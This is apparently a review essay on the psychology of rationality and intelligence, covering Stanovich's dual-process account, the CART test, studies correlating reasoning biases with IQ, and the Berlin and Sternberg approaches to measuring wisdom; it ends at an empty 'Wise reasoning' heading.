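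The Linda problem, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised, shows why it helps to distinguish failing to notice from failing to override. People are told that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that as a philosophy student she cared about discrimination and social justice and marched against nuclear weapons. They are then asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank clerk, or that she is a bank clerk and an active feminist. Most people choose the second. But every feminist bank clerk is a bank clerk, so the second can't be more probable than the first.

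Stanovich thinks most people who get the Linda problem wrong never notice a difficulty. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould did, writing that he knew the right answer but a voice in his head kept insisting that Linda couldn't be just a bank clerk. If Gould had given in, Stanovich would have called it a failure to override. Failing to notice a difficulty and failing to override produce the same wrong answer, so researchers can't distinguish them by test scores, though they sometimes can by other measures. The psychologist Wim De Neys and his colleagues found that on some problems, people who answer wrongly show signs of having detected a conflict, such as a slower response or greater physiological arousal.

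Two further kinds of error don't fit this scheme neatly. One occurs when people make an effort but don't consider every possibility. A puzzle in Orbiter seems to work this way. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. But more than 80% of people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married.

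The other kind comes from what Stanovich calls contaminated mindware, meaning beliefs that mislead people. More effort won't correct these errors, because they begin with a false belief. A gambler who thinks that a run of reds makes black more likely on the next spin may calculate his bets carefully and still lose money because of that belief.

Right answers can also come quickly. A statistician may recognise a base-rate problem at once because years of practice have made the rule automatic. The bat and ball problem also depends somewhat on knowledge, since it is easier for people who are used to arithmetic or in the habit of checking sums. Stanovich accepts that no single task isolates one kind of error. A wrong answer is therefore weaker evidence of a careless disposition, because the person may never have learned the rule.

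### Gigerenzer's objections

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that research of this kind exaggerates human irrationality. Rules of thumb, or heuristics, usually serve people well in the situations where they normally use them. For instance, someone guessing which of two foreign cities is larger will often be right if they choose the one they have heard of. He thinks many supposed errors appear because psychologists set artificial problems in unhelpful formats. The virus problem is hard in percentages but fairly easy in natural frequencies, so the percentages may be causing the errors. In the Linda problem, people may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and a feminist bank clerk makes a more plausible story than just a bank clerk.

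Stanovich concedes much of the point about heuristics. He told Beautiful Minds that the vast majority of Type 1 responses are rational, and that his own group should have stressed this more. But he distinguishes benign environments from hostile ones. A benign environment has useful cues and nobody who exploits people for relying on them. He argues that advertising makes modern life fairly hostile. A shopper who picks the brand she recognises is using the same rule as the person guessing about cities, but she recognises it because a company paid to advertise it. Even if he is right, we can't tell from laboratory puzzles how much of life resembles advertising.

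Stanovich and West also appeal to differences between people. They found correlations of about .25 to .40 among eight reasoning tasks, and higher ones after correcting for unreliability. This is evidence that wrong answers are not only momentary slips, because a momentary slip on one problem would not make someone more likely to slip on the next. People with higher intelligence scores also tend to give the textbook answer on many such tasks. This is evidence against the view that the textbook answer is the less sensible one, but it is not conclusive, because people who do well on tests may also be better at working out what a psychologist wants to hear.

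Gigerenzer's case is stronger for some problems than for others. "Probable" has a looser everyday meaning, so some people who get the Linda problem wrong may have sensibly answered a different question. But in the bat and ball problem, 10 pence is wrong on any reading. The virus problem falls in between. A clearer format would help, but patients and doctors do encounter percentages and need to be able to interpret them.

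Gigerenzer also disputes the theory behind the tasks. In 2011 he described dual-process theories as a step backwards from precise theories. With Arie Kruglanski he argued that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, so there is no need for two kinds of process. Evans and Stanovich agree that theorists have used too many labels, and that the many attributes listed for each type of thinking, such as fast and unconscious for one and slow and conscious for the other, don't reliably occur together. They have dropped the terms "System 1" and "System 2", which suggest that each type of thinking has a single system behind it. They now define the distinction only by working memory and decoupling, which allows intuition to follow rules.

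The dispute over whether there is more than one kind of thinking matters little for the relation between intelligence and rationality. Even if all thinking were of one kind, people could differ in how readily they question their first answer, and this readiness could be partly independent of how well they work out a second one.

### The Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking

In 2016 Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a prototype test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), in their book *The Rationality Quotient*. Stanovich describes it in Visser's *Interview with Keith Stanovich (2016)*. It has twenty subtests, sixteen of which measure performance. Some of these test epistemic rationality, for example whether people ignore base rates, feel too sure of what they know, or judge evidence more favourably when it supports their own side ("myside bias"). Others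 test instrumental rationality, such as whether people's choices change with irrelevant details of wording. The CART also covers practical knowledge, including numeracy, personal finance and risk.

The other four subtests are questionnaires about contaminated mindware, such as superstition, hostility to science and belief in conspiracy theories. People could fake their answers to these, and scores on three of the four correlate slightly with the wish to make a good impression. Stanovich says that leaving out all four would hardly change people's relative scores on the full test. Four more questionnaires measure thinking dispositions but don't count towards the total. These dispositions are central to his theory, but they affect the score only through performance on the tasks.

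The subtests have a median reliability of .73, but four fall below .60. The total score has a reliability of .86 by Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the parts of a test rank people. A single component accounts for 30.7% of the variance across the twenty subtests, compared with 40–60% for g in intelligence tests. Four components together account for 48.6%.

Stanovich doesn't think this counts against the test. He compares rational thinking to driving skill, which includes braking, cornering and knowing the rules of the road. These would all matter to road safety even if being good at one barely predicted being good at another. He considers rationality a formative construct, meaning that it is made up of its components, whereas g is supposed to be a single trait that shows up in many tests. Life stress is also formative. Divorce and losing a job both add to it, but we don't expect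 one to cause the other.

A total score is hard to interpret on this view, because two people with the same total could be irrational in different ways. Stanovich told Beautiful Minds that constructing a composite score was one of his greatest regrets, since it wrongly suggested a single trait like g. The CART also doesn't produce a "rationality quotient" comparable to an IQ, because in 2016 it had no norms, the scores from a large population that show whether a person's score is high or low. The John Templeton Foundation, which funded the work, describes it as more a proof of concept than a finished product.

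### Thin and broad rationality

The aspects of rationality that Stanovich lists for the CART do not include whether a person's goals are worth having. In 1983 the political scientist Jon Elster distinguished a thin theory of rationality from a broad one. The thin theory takes a person's goals as given and covers only epistemic and instrumental rationality. Progress Focused's *A Plea for Broad Rationality* (2016) illustrates it with a politician who wants to replace democracy with a dictatorship and spreads fear to win support. If spreading fear works, he is rational in the thin sense.

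Psychologists can measure this kind of rationality without judging what people ought to want. Big Questions Online's *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?* explains that decision theorists look for consistency. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, and irrelevant context shouldn't change the order. A person whose preferences follow such rules behaves as if maximising utility, whatever the preferences are for. The politician is consistent by this standard if he prefers dictatorship to monarchy, monarchy to democracy and dictatorship to democracy, as long as irrelevant changes, such as different wording, don't reverse his ranking.

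The same politician could be good with probabilities, realistic about risk and free of superstition, and so get an excellent score on the CART while working to abolish elections. The part of the test most likely to count against him is its treatment of short-term rewards, where people lose marks for giving these rewards too much weight at the expense of their long-term well-being. But that part considers only the test-taker's own well-being, so a patient dictator would do very well on it.

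Stanovich finds the thin view of rationality, which takes people's current desires as given, too narrow. In *Meta-Rationality in Cognitive Science*, he observes that most of the debate about human rationality has relied on a narrow conception like this, and that only a minority of theorists have refused to take those desires as given. Broad rationality also includes evaluating them. *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (Stanovich, 2008) explains part of this evaluation in terms of second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that she didn't want it. Her first-order preference is to smoke, and her second-order preference is to prefer not smoking. The philosopher Robert Nozick called bringing the two levels into agreement "rational integration". She could achieve it by losing the desire to smoke, or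 by deciding that she doesn't mind having it.

To form a second-order preference, a person has to step back from a desire and imagine having a different one, which takes decoupling. Stanovich argues that this ability is separate from the motive to use it. Following the philosopher David Velleman, he identifies the motive as a desire to act in accordance with reasons and calls it the master rationality motive. If he is right, an intelligent person could be capable of examining their goals but never feel any need to.

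This kind of criticism also doesn't guarantee good goals. A dictator who wants power, and on reflection is glad that he wants it, has no conflict to resolve. Stanovich recognises a related difficulty in a passage reproduced in *Stanovich on CEV* (CEV is "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal for what a powerful AI should aim at). He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who repair their boat at sea, standing on some planks, possibly rotten, while they replace others. In the same way, people judge their desires by higher-order values that may themselves be harmful, perhaps because they adopted those values from someone else without examining them.

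Stanovich told Orbiter that there is no single rational set of high-level values, so he doesn't expect even perfectly rational people to agree about them. In the United States, for example, the gap between the richest tenth and the middle has grown more than the gap between the middle and the poor. Some policies that narrow one gap may widen the other, and people can't determine which gap matters more by learning more economics. He considers it a form of myside bias to think that everyone would share one's politics if they were more intelligent, rational or wise. Including wisdom in that list is contentious, because some psychologists define wisdom partly as skill in balancing competing interests.

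The ability to evaluate its own goals could also make an AI system less predictable. In a 2024 paper that Stanovich discusses with Beautiful Minds, the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that if human-like intelligence requires this ability, a human-like AI could make choices that change what it most deeply values. Their argument depends on whether human-like intelligence does require it. A system might predict and plan extremely well without evaluating its goals. It then wouldn't change them in this way, but it also wouldn't notice a bad goal.

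## Correlations between rationality tests and intelligence tests

If IQ tests mostly measure what Stanovich calls the algorithmic mind, a high IQ should give people only limited protection against the classic reasoning errors. Psychologists have checked this by giving the same people IQ tests and rationality tests, and have found correlations from about zero to about .70. The size of the correlation depends partly on which errors the researchers study, and partly on whether they use one reasoning task, add up the scores on many, or estimate what several tasks have in common.

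### Single biases

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which many biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. These included the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with something because of what they have already spent on it; framing effects, in which they choose differently when only the wording of the options changes; and the conjunction effect, the error in the Linda problem.

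In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found that more able participants were better at avoiding some other biases, including belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is true. Suppose someone argues that all living things need water and roses need water, so roses are living things. The conclusion is true but the argument is invalid, since the same reasoning would show that a steam engine is alive because it also needs water.

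Intelligence seems to help mainly when something warns people to be careful. In belief-bias experiments, researchers usually give such a warning by telling participants to ignore what they know about the conclusion and judge only the logic. Many of the studies that found no correlation used between-subjects designs, in which each participant sees only one version of a problem. For example, one group might judge how likely Linda is to be a bank clerk, and another how likely she is to be a feminist bank clerk, so nobody has a reason to compare the two descriptions. Stanovich and West propose that intelligence helps people suppress a tempting answer once they know they should, but does much less to help them notice the problem.

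In between-subjects designs, participants don't have individual bias scores, so researchers have to compare the size of the effect among more and less able participants, and a small difference between the groups is easy to miss. Tasks that do give each person a score usually show some relation to intelligence. In 2014 Stanovich and West put the typical correlation between intelligence and tasks in probabilistic or scientific reasoning at .20 to .35, which is 4 to 12% shared variance.

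### Myside bias and the bias blind spot

Myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it favours one's own view, is the clearest case of a bias that intelligence doesn't reduce. In one experiment, Stanovich and West told American students that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78.4% of them thought the United States should ban it. A second group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the car it actually described, and only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. Students above the median in intelligence showed the bias as strongly as those below it.

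The two versions differed in more than nationality, because only one named a familiar model. But other methods have given the same result. Stanovich and West examined 15 issues on which people's opinions followed their circumstances. Smokers, for example, were less willing than nonsmokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The more able students were no less biased on any of the 15. In the 1980s, David Perkins found that more intelligent people produced more arguments about an issue, but that intelligence was much less related to the number of arguments they produced against their own position.

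Nearly all this research used university students, so restriction of range could have hidden a relation. This is probably not the whole explanation, because several of the correlations were zero, and the usual correction multiplies the correlation, so a zero correlation stays zero. Myside bias is also relevant to the later comparison with wisdom, because psychologists commonly consider attention to other people's perspectives part of wisdom.

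People also tend to see biases in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich studied it in 2012 by asking people how prone they and others were to various biases. Stanovich told Orbiter that none of the blind spots they measured was smaller in people of higher cognitive ability. If anything, the more able participants had slightly larger ones. People with larger blind spots generally did no better on tests of the biases, which suggests that the more able participants were not simply right to consider themselves less biased than average.

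In his New Yorker article about this study, "Why smart people are stupid", Jonah Lehrer claimed that smart people are more susceptible to cognitive biases. Lehrer misread the study, according to *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong. West and his colleagues state twice in their paper that most biases are less common among people of higher ability. The bias blind spot and myside bias are exceptions.

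### The Cognitive Reflection Test

The bat and ball problem is one of three questions in Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test. Another concerns a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. On which day does it cover half the lake? The answer is day 47, but many people think of day 24.

Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011), in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, gave the three-question test to 346 students. More than half got no question right, and only 6.6% got all three. The students also answered 15 classic problems on biases and five on deductive logic, which the researchers combined into a score for rational thinking. The Cognitive Reflection Test correlated with this score at .49. A short intelligence test of vocabulary and pattern completion correlated with the score at .41, and adding a working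 memory test raised this to .47.

Since the Cognitive Reflection Test itself correlated at about .40 with intelligence, it might have predicted rational thinking only because intelligent people do well on both. Toplak and colleagues checked by adding groups of predictors to a regression one at a time and recording how much more of the variance in rational thinking each explained:

| Predictors, in order of entry | Additional variance explained |
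|---|---|
| Vocabulary and pattern completion | 17.3% |
| Working memory, task switching and inhibition | 5.6% |
| Questionnaires on thinking dispositions | 2.1% |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 11.2% |

Three short questions therefore explained a good deal that the other measures had not. Toplak and colleagues think this is because the test records whether people actually accept the first answer that occurs to them, whereas a questionnaire relies on people to report whether they tend to.

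Their result is less impressive because the predictor is so similar to what it predicts. The lily pad question is a reasoning problem with a tempting wrong answer, and so are many of the 15 problems. Toplak and colleagues accept that the Cognitive Reflection Test is itself partly a measure of rational thinking. Some of the 11.2% could also reflect skill with numbers, which a vocabulary test and a pattern test barely measure. The study does support the idea that reasoning problems share something that a short intelligence test measures poorly.

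The score for the 15 problems also had a reliability of only .48, so no predictor could be expected to correlate with it at more than about .70, the square root of .48. Much of the variance that intelligence left unexplained must have been measurement error, and that part is not evidence of a separate trait.

### Whole batteries and Ritchie's objection

Longer tests reduce the noise. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, cite several studies that combined many reasoning tasks, and the correlations are clearly higher than for single tasks:

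| Measure of rationality | Measure of intelligence | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanovich and West's composite (1998) | SAT, the American university entrance test | .53 | 28% |
| Decision-Making Competence inventory (2007) | Reading comprehension | .50 | 25% |
| Decision-Making Competence inventory (2007) | Raven's Matrices, a test of fluid intelligence | .61 | 37% |
| Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (2016) | Analogies, antonyms and a word checklist | .695 | 48% |

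The last of these figures comes from Stanovich, West and Toplak's book, *The Rationality Quotient*. In a review, the psychologist Stuart Ritchie (2017) sharply criticized them for presenting rationality as something IQ tests don't measure and then reporting that a brief set of verbal tests explained nearly half the variance in their new measure. (He also mistakenly wrote that the two shared over two-thirds of their variance. A correlation of .695 means they shared 48%.) He expected the overlap to be larger with a fuller intelligence test and with latent variables.

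Ritchie's second complaint concerned the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two tests measure different things because they have different names. To avoid it, the inventors of a new test should show that it has incremental validity, meaning that it predicts something important that existing tests don't. Stanovich, West and Toplak wrote in their preface that they were not concerned with incremental validity, which Ritchie found baffling. He did not want research on rationality to stop, and he agreed that the correlation left room for smart people to do stupid things.

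In an interview with Orbiter about the book, Stanovich argued that a separate test is needed because IQ tests don't ask people to make judgements or decisions, even though many definitions of intelligence mention both. This doesn't rebut Ritchie's appeal to Spearman's principle of the "indifference of the indicator", which holds that tests with quite different content can measure the same general ability.

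Stanovich and West made a better argument in 2014, before they had these results. They wrote that correlations of .20 to .35 allow large discrepancies between a person's intelligence and rationality, even after corrections for unreliability and restricted range. A correlation of .695 allows less discrepancy, but still a fair amount. If both scores are normally distributed, about 26% of people with above-average intelligence would score below average on the rationality test.

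Only part of the remaining variance is error. The test's total score has a reliability of .86, so about 14% of its variance is error. Subtracting this and the 48% shared with the verbal tests leaves about 38%, which reflects consistent differences between people that the verbal tests didn't predict. A fuller intelligence test would probably account for some of it, as Ritchie says.

It may seem odd that the same group of researchers found .20 to .35 for single tasks and .695 for a whole battery. The two results are in fact compatible. Suppose a test has *k* equally weighted parts, which correlate on average at *a* with intelligence and at *b* with one another. The total then correlates with intelligence at

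*r* = *ka* ÷ √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*b*)

The Comprehensive Assessment has 20 subtests, and its reliability of .86 implies that they correlate with one another at about .24 on average. If each subtest correlated with intelligence at .20, the total score would correlate with it at .38. Subtest correlations of .35 would give .66, and .37 would be enough to give .70. The total correlates more strongly than the individual subtests because adding them up tends to cancel their separate errors and quirks, while anything they share accumulates. These numbers are approximate because the real test does not weight its subtests equally.

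By the same arithmetic, one or two subtests unrelated to intelligence would barely lower the battery's overall correlation. That correlation can therefore show whether intelligent people reason better in general, but not whether they are fairer to views they dislike. In tests of myside bias, which measure this, more intelligent people are hardly any fairer than others.

### Decisions in everyday life

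Some evidence on incremental validity comes from the Decision-Making Competence inventory. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff used the Decision Outcomes Inventory to count the bad outcomes people had experienced, such as bankruptcy, and compared these counts with their competence scores. Burgoyne and colleagues report that in this study, people with lower competence scores had worse outcomes even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence.

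This is the sort of result Ritchie asked for, though it concerns a different test from the one he reviewed. It also has a common weakness. Any one test measures fluid intelligence imperfectly, so controlling for the score removes only part of the influence of intelligence. A second test that partly measures intelligence can then appear to add something new when it is only measuring the part of intelligence that the first test missed. Latent variables reduce this problem.

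### A latent-variable study

Burgoyne and colleagues used this method with 331 people aged 18 to 35 from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the surrounding city of Atlanta. About half had no college education, so restriction of range was probably less severe than in the usual student sample. Participants took ten tests of cognitive ability, of which three measured fluid intelligence, three working memory and four attention control. They also did four tasks meant to measure rationality:

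- In the Wason selection task, participants see four cards, showing for example A, D, 4 and 7, and a rule that any card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. They choose the two cards that would test the rule. Most people pick A and 4, but the right choice is A and 7, because an A on the back of the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing on the back of the 4 could.
- In the conjunction task, they answer seven problems like the one about Linda.
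- In the stereotype task, they learn, for instance, that a sample contains 996 women and 4 men, read a stereotypically male description of someone drawn at random, and say whether this person is more likely to be a man or a woman.
- In the diagnostic task, they estimate probabilities from a base rate and a test result, as in the virus problem.

On the diagnostic task, people who did better on the other rationality tasks and on the intelligence tests gave answers that were further from the correct one. Stanovich and West found the same in 1998. Burgoyne and colleagues left the task out of their main analysis. They suspect that the problems were confusing, because some didn't state the false-positive rate, but they acknowledge that one could also read the result as evidence against any general ability to think rationally.

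The other three tasks correlated positively, and the researchers used them to estimate a rationality factor. A task's loading is its correlation with the factor. The conjunction task loaded at .86, the stereotype task at .57 and the Wason task at .33, so the factor mainly represents reasoning about probability. The Wason task was so hard that the average score was 0.74 out of 10, and scores bunched near zero limit how strongly a task can correlate with anything else.

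This rationality factor correlated at .54 with general intelligence (29% shared variance) and at .56 with fluid intelligence. The model fitted much worse when the researchers fixed the correlation at 1, so the two factors are related but distinct. Ritchie had expected latent variables to give an even higher correlation than .695. The correlation here was lower, but the tasks were different and covered much less ground, so the comparison provides little evidence about the Comprehensive Assessment itself.

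In this one study, measurement error explains much of the gap between single-task and latent-factor correlations. The stereotype task correlated at .33 with Raven's Matrices, and the conjunction task at .39. Spearman's correction, with reliabilities of .46 for the stereotype task, .69 for the conjunction task and .81 for Raven's, raises these correlations to .54 and .52, close to the latent result. But it raises the Wason task's correlation with Raven's only from .19 to about .26.

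Burgoyne and colleagues also tested whether the rationality tasks had anything in common besides general intelligence (g). They fitted a model in which every test could load on g and the three rationality tasks could also load on a second factor. The tasks loaded on that second factor at .73 (conjunction), .48 (stereotype) and .27 (Wason), each more strongly than on g. This is fairly direct evidence against the view that rationality tests correlate with one another only because they all measure intelligence.

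What the second factor represents is less clear. The conjunction and stereotype tasks both describe a person who fits a stereotype and ask which of two statements about that person is more likely. Campbell and Fiske's old warning applies, because two tests in the same format may agree on account of the format. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend using more varied formats in future. The estimate of the original rationality factor is also delicate. In a one-factor model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so with three tests one can work out each loading by hand. The three correlations were .49, .29 and .19, and for the conjunction task

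loading = √(.49 × .29 ÷ .19) ≈ .86

If the weakest of the three correlations had been .15 instead of .19, the conjunction task's loading would have been .97 and the factor would have been almost identical to that task. A difference of .04 between correlations could easily arise by chance.

Another problem with the stereotype task is that the "wrong" answer may be reasonable. One question describes Kurt, a single man who works long hours on Wall Street and wears Armani suits, and asks whether he lives in a condo or a farmhouse. The sample contains about 332 farmhouse residents for every condo resident. But if the description is about 300 times more common among condo residents, the two considerations nearly cancel out, and either answer is defensible. Gigerenzer's complaint about artificial problems seems justified here.

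### The role of attention control

Attention control is the ability to stay focused on a goal and resist automatic responses. In the antisaccade task, for example, an asterisk flashes on one side of the screen and participants must look at the other side, where a letter appears for a tenth of a second. Anyone who looks at the flash will miss the letter. A reasoning problem with a tempting wrong answer may require similar restraint.

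Burgoyne and colleagues found that rationality correlated .49 with attention control and .44 with working memory. Once they took attention control into account, the relation between working memory and rationality fell to .10 and was no longer statistically significant, while the relation between fluid intelligence and rationality fell from .56 to .32. People with good working memories may therefore do better on rationality tasks mainly because they can control their attention. Fluid intelligence seems to help in some additional way, and the researchers speculate that it helps people come up with new hypotheses.

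These figures are tentative. At first, attention control and fluid intelligence correlated at .93, too closely for the analysis to distinguish them. The researchers therefore dropped the attention task most closely related to fluid intelligence, and the correlation fell to about .85. The remaining three tasks correlated with one another at only .11 to .31. Another choice of tasks might have given attention control a larger or smaller role, and the researchers say the result needs replication.

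There is also evidence that intelligent people don't always need to override a wrong first answer. Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018), in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?*, gave people problems in which logic or statistics conflicted with what they believed, and asked them to judge sometimes by one and sometimes by the other. People of high ability did better when judging by logic or statistics than when judging by belief, and the reverse was true for people of low ability. This held with or without a tight deadline. For the more able participants, the statistics even interfered with judging by belief. Part of the correlation between intelligence and rationality may therefore arise because intelligent people's first answers are better.

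Burgoyne and colleagues didn't measure thinking dispositions, so they can't say how much of the 71% of variance in rationality that g left unexplained is due to a disposition to stop and think. Studies that measured dispositions with questionnaires have found a small effect. In a 2008 study of 793 students by West, Toplak and Stanovich, dispositions explained 3% of the variance in rationality beyond what SAT scores explained, close to the 2.1% that Toplak and colleagues found later. People may be poor judges of their own habits of thought, so these figures could understate the role of dispositions. Burgoyne and colleagues suspect that the figures overstate it, because attention control would account for some of what the questionnaires seem to explain.

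### Whether rationality is one trait

The correlations among rationality tasks are mostly positive but low. Toplak and colleagues used 15 problems. Of the 105 pairs of problems, 86 correlated positively, but only 39 of those correlations were significant. Each problem was a single question, which is a very noisy measure, so we would expect low correlations. However, longer tests haven't produced a single strong factor either, and several research groups have needed more than one factor to describe people's scores. One of these groups, led by Predrag Teovanović, presented its results in 2015 as evidence against a one-factor theory of rationality.

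This is compatible with Stanovich's view that rationality, like driving, is a collection of skills. But it means that the correlation between "rationality" and intelligence depends on which skills are tested. A battery with a lot of probability and numeracy in it will correlate strongly with IQ, and one made up mostly of myside bias tasks would probably correlate weakly. The correlations of .54 and .695 are both accurate for the particular sets of tasks used, and there is no reason to expect a single true figure.

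A 2016 study by Simon Jackson, Sabina Kleitman and colleagues may explain why the tasks correlate. According to Burgoyne and colleagues, participants did better on reasoning problems if they had higher fluid intelligence, gave less weight to each piece of evidence as it came in, and required more evidence before deciding. Together, these three characteristics fully accounted for the correlations among the reasoning tests. If that result holds up, psychologists may not need a general trait of rationality to explain why people who avoid one error tend to avoid others. They would still need more than intelligence, because how much evidence a person wants before deciding is closer to a thinking disposition than to an ability.

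## How psychologists define and score wisdom

Most tests of rational thinking, such as the bat and ball problem, have right answers. Wisdom is harder to score because many of the situations that call for it, such as a good friend phoning to say that he has decided to kill himself, have no established right answer. Psychologists therefore have to decide what makes a response wise, and they have chosen different criteria. Some score what people know about life and how many points of view they consider, while others ask people how much compassion they feel. Under some of these definitions, a clever person with bad aims can count as wise.

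### The Berlin paradigm

The friend's phone call is one of the problems in the Berlin paradigm, which Paul Baltes and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development began to develop in the 1980s. In *Wisdom*, Baltes and Staudinger (2000) define wisdom as expertise in the conduct and meaning of life. This expertise includes knowledge of the human condition and of how to plan, manage and understand a good life. People acquire it as they do expertise in chess, through long practice and often with mentors' help, although its subject has much vaguer boundaries.

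Participants first practise thinking aloud. An interviewer then describes a difficult problem in the life of an invented person, and they say whatever occurs to them about what that person could consider and do. One problem concerns people who look back on their lives and realise that they haven't achieved what they planned. The researchers record and transcribe the answers, and judges who have trained with a manual score each one from 1 to 7 on five criteria:

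- Factual knowledge covers human nature, relationships, social norms and the ways lives develop.
- Procedural knowledge is knowing how to give advice, weigh goals, handle conflicts and fall back on another plan.
- Lifespan contextualism means relating the problem to family, work, culture and history, and to the person's past and future.
- Value relativism means recognising and tolerating differences in what people value.
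- Recognising and managing uncertainty means accepting that knowledge is limited and the future unknown, and having ways to cope with both.

Any expert needs factual and procedural knowledge, but Baltes and Staudinger regard contextualism, relativism and the handling of uncertainty as specific to wisdom. They add that relativism has limits, since a wise person still recognises some universal values.

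In another of the problems, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away. Baltes and Staudinger print shortened versions of one answer that scored low and one that scored high. They don't give the marks for each criterion, but it is fairly easy to see where the two speakers differ:

| Criterion | Speaker with the low score | Speaker with the high score |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Mentions nothing about marriage except that 15 is too young | Thinks marriage at 15 is usually a bad idea, but knows of circumstances that could make a case unusual |
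| Procedural knowledge | Would tell the girl that it isn't possible | Would think about how to talk to her and what state she is in emotionally |
| Lifespan contextualism | Ignores her circumstances | Wonders whether she is terminally ill, has just lost her parents, or lives in another culture or period |
| Value relativism | Calls the idea crazy and irresponsible | Allows that she may have grown up with different values |
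| Uncertainty | Has no doubts, even after further questions | Says the problem only looks easy, and suggests several explanations |

The low scorer may well be right that the girl shouldn't marry, and the high scorer starts from much the same opinion. The judges mark the thinking that a speaker displays, so a sound conclusion by itself adds little to the score. This probably favours people who like to talk. A grandmother who has dealt with many unhappy teenagers might say only "No, but let's find out what's wrong", and her transcript would show little of what she knows. The high scorer, at least in the shortened version, never asks whom the girl wants to marry or whether anyone is pressuring her, which most people would want to know before advising her.

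The paradigm works fairly well as a measure. Scores on the five criteria correlate with one another at .50 to .77, and adults retested after a year get similar scores, with correlations of .65 to .94. Very high scores are rare. Baltes and Staudinger generally call an answer wise only if it scores above 5 on every criterion. Clinical psychologists averaged only 3.8 in two studies, though they did better than people of similar age and education in other professions. Across four studies of 533 people aged 20 to 89, average scores were flat from about age 25 to 75.

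The scoring criteria seem to capture something that people outside psychology recognise as wisdom. Baltes and his colleagues checked whether psychologists do well because psychologists wrote the test. They had a panel of non-psychologists nominate wise public figures, and narrowed 156 candidates to 21, none of them a psychologist. The nominees did at least as well as clinical psychologists of the same age range, and scored highest of any group on the problem of the suicidal friend. The nominees were presumably good talkers, but education alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the comparison groups included graduates from other fields.

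Baltes and Staudinger acknowledge that they had almost no evidence about how wisdom scores relate to behaviour or whether high scorers manage their own lives better than other people do.

In their general account, Baltes and Staudinger say that wise people use their knowledge for their own good and that of others, but none of the five criteria scores this either. They had treated good intentions as part of practically all the criteria, and by 2000 they were considering whether to add a criterion to make this explicit. Without one, a swindler who sells worthless investments to disappointed retired people could give an excellent answer when asked about people who haven't achieved what they planned. He may understand regret very well, know how it varies with family and career, respect his customers' different values and be realistic about what he can't predict, and the judges couldn't tell from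 the transcript what he does with his knowledge.

### Sternberg's balance theory

In his balance theory, published in 1998, Sternberg defines wisdom as the application of tacit knowledge towards a common good, so a swindler cannot count as wise. Tacit knowledge is what people learn from experience without being taught it directly, such as when to raise a complaint and with whom. To apply it wisely, a person has to balance their own interests with those of other people and of something wider, such as a community or an institution, and balance the short term against the long term. They also have to choose whether to adapt to their environment, shape it or leave it for another.

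Suppose a headteacher presses her staff to raise pupils' marks. One teacher has to consider her own job, the interests of her pupils and colleagues, and the wider interest of everyone who relies on honest marks. She could adapt by doing as the head asks, which would avoid conflict this term but might leave her pupils unprepared later. She could try to shape the school by persuading the head to change the policy, and if that failed, she could leave. According to Sternberg, her choice is wise if it balances all these considerations for the common good. A colleague who understood the school's politics just as well, but used that tacit knowledge to get the head dismissed and take her job, would not be wise.

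The theory also differs from the Berlin paradigm in that Sternberg is concerned more with the solutions people reach than with how they think about a problem, as Glück and Weststrate (2022) point out in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*. The high-scoring answer about the 15-year-old is hard to evaluate by that standard, because the speaker never quite says what anyone should do.

The theory gives the teacher no formula for weighing her interests against her pupils', and people with different values will weigh them differently. Two people could sincerely aim at the common good and still disagree about what it is. Baltes and Staudinger found much in common between Sternberg's theory and their own, but in 2000 they described his as largely theoretical. Wisdom as Sternberg defines it is harder to score than a think-aloud answer, because a judge would have to decide whether a solution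 served the common good, which may depend on consequences that nobody can foresee.

Sternberg also used the theory to explain why clever people do foolish things. *Why Smart People Can Be So Foolish* (2004) treats foolishness as a lack of wisdom and traces it to several fallacies. People who have always been praised for their intelligence may come to think that only their own interests matter (egocentrism), that they know everything they need to know (omniscience), that they can do whatever they like (omnipotence) and that nobody will catch them (invulnerability). A finance director who hides a bad quarter's losses, certain that he will recover the money before the auditors look, could be committing all four fallacies.

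Three of these fallacies are false beliefs about oneself, so Stanovich could classify them as contaminated mindware. Egocentrism need not involve a false belief. A thief who correctly judges that he will get away with a theft has made no factual mistake and is rational in the thin sense, but he is still unwise under the balance theory because he ignores everyone else's interests. Most people would hesitate to call him foolish, which suggests that Sternberg's "foolishness" covers both bad judgement and selfishness.

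It is also hard to know whether clever people are especially prone to these fallacies, because scandals attract more attention when the people involved are brilliant. To test the explanation, researchers would have to compare how often people of high and average intelligence hold such beliefs.

### Wise reasoning

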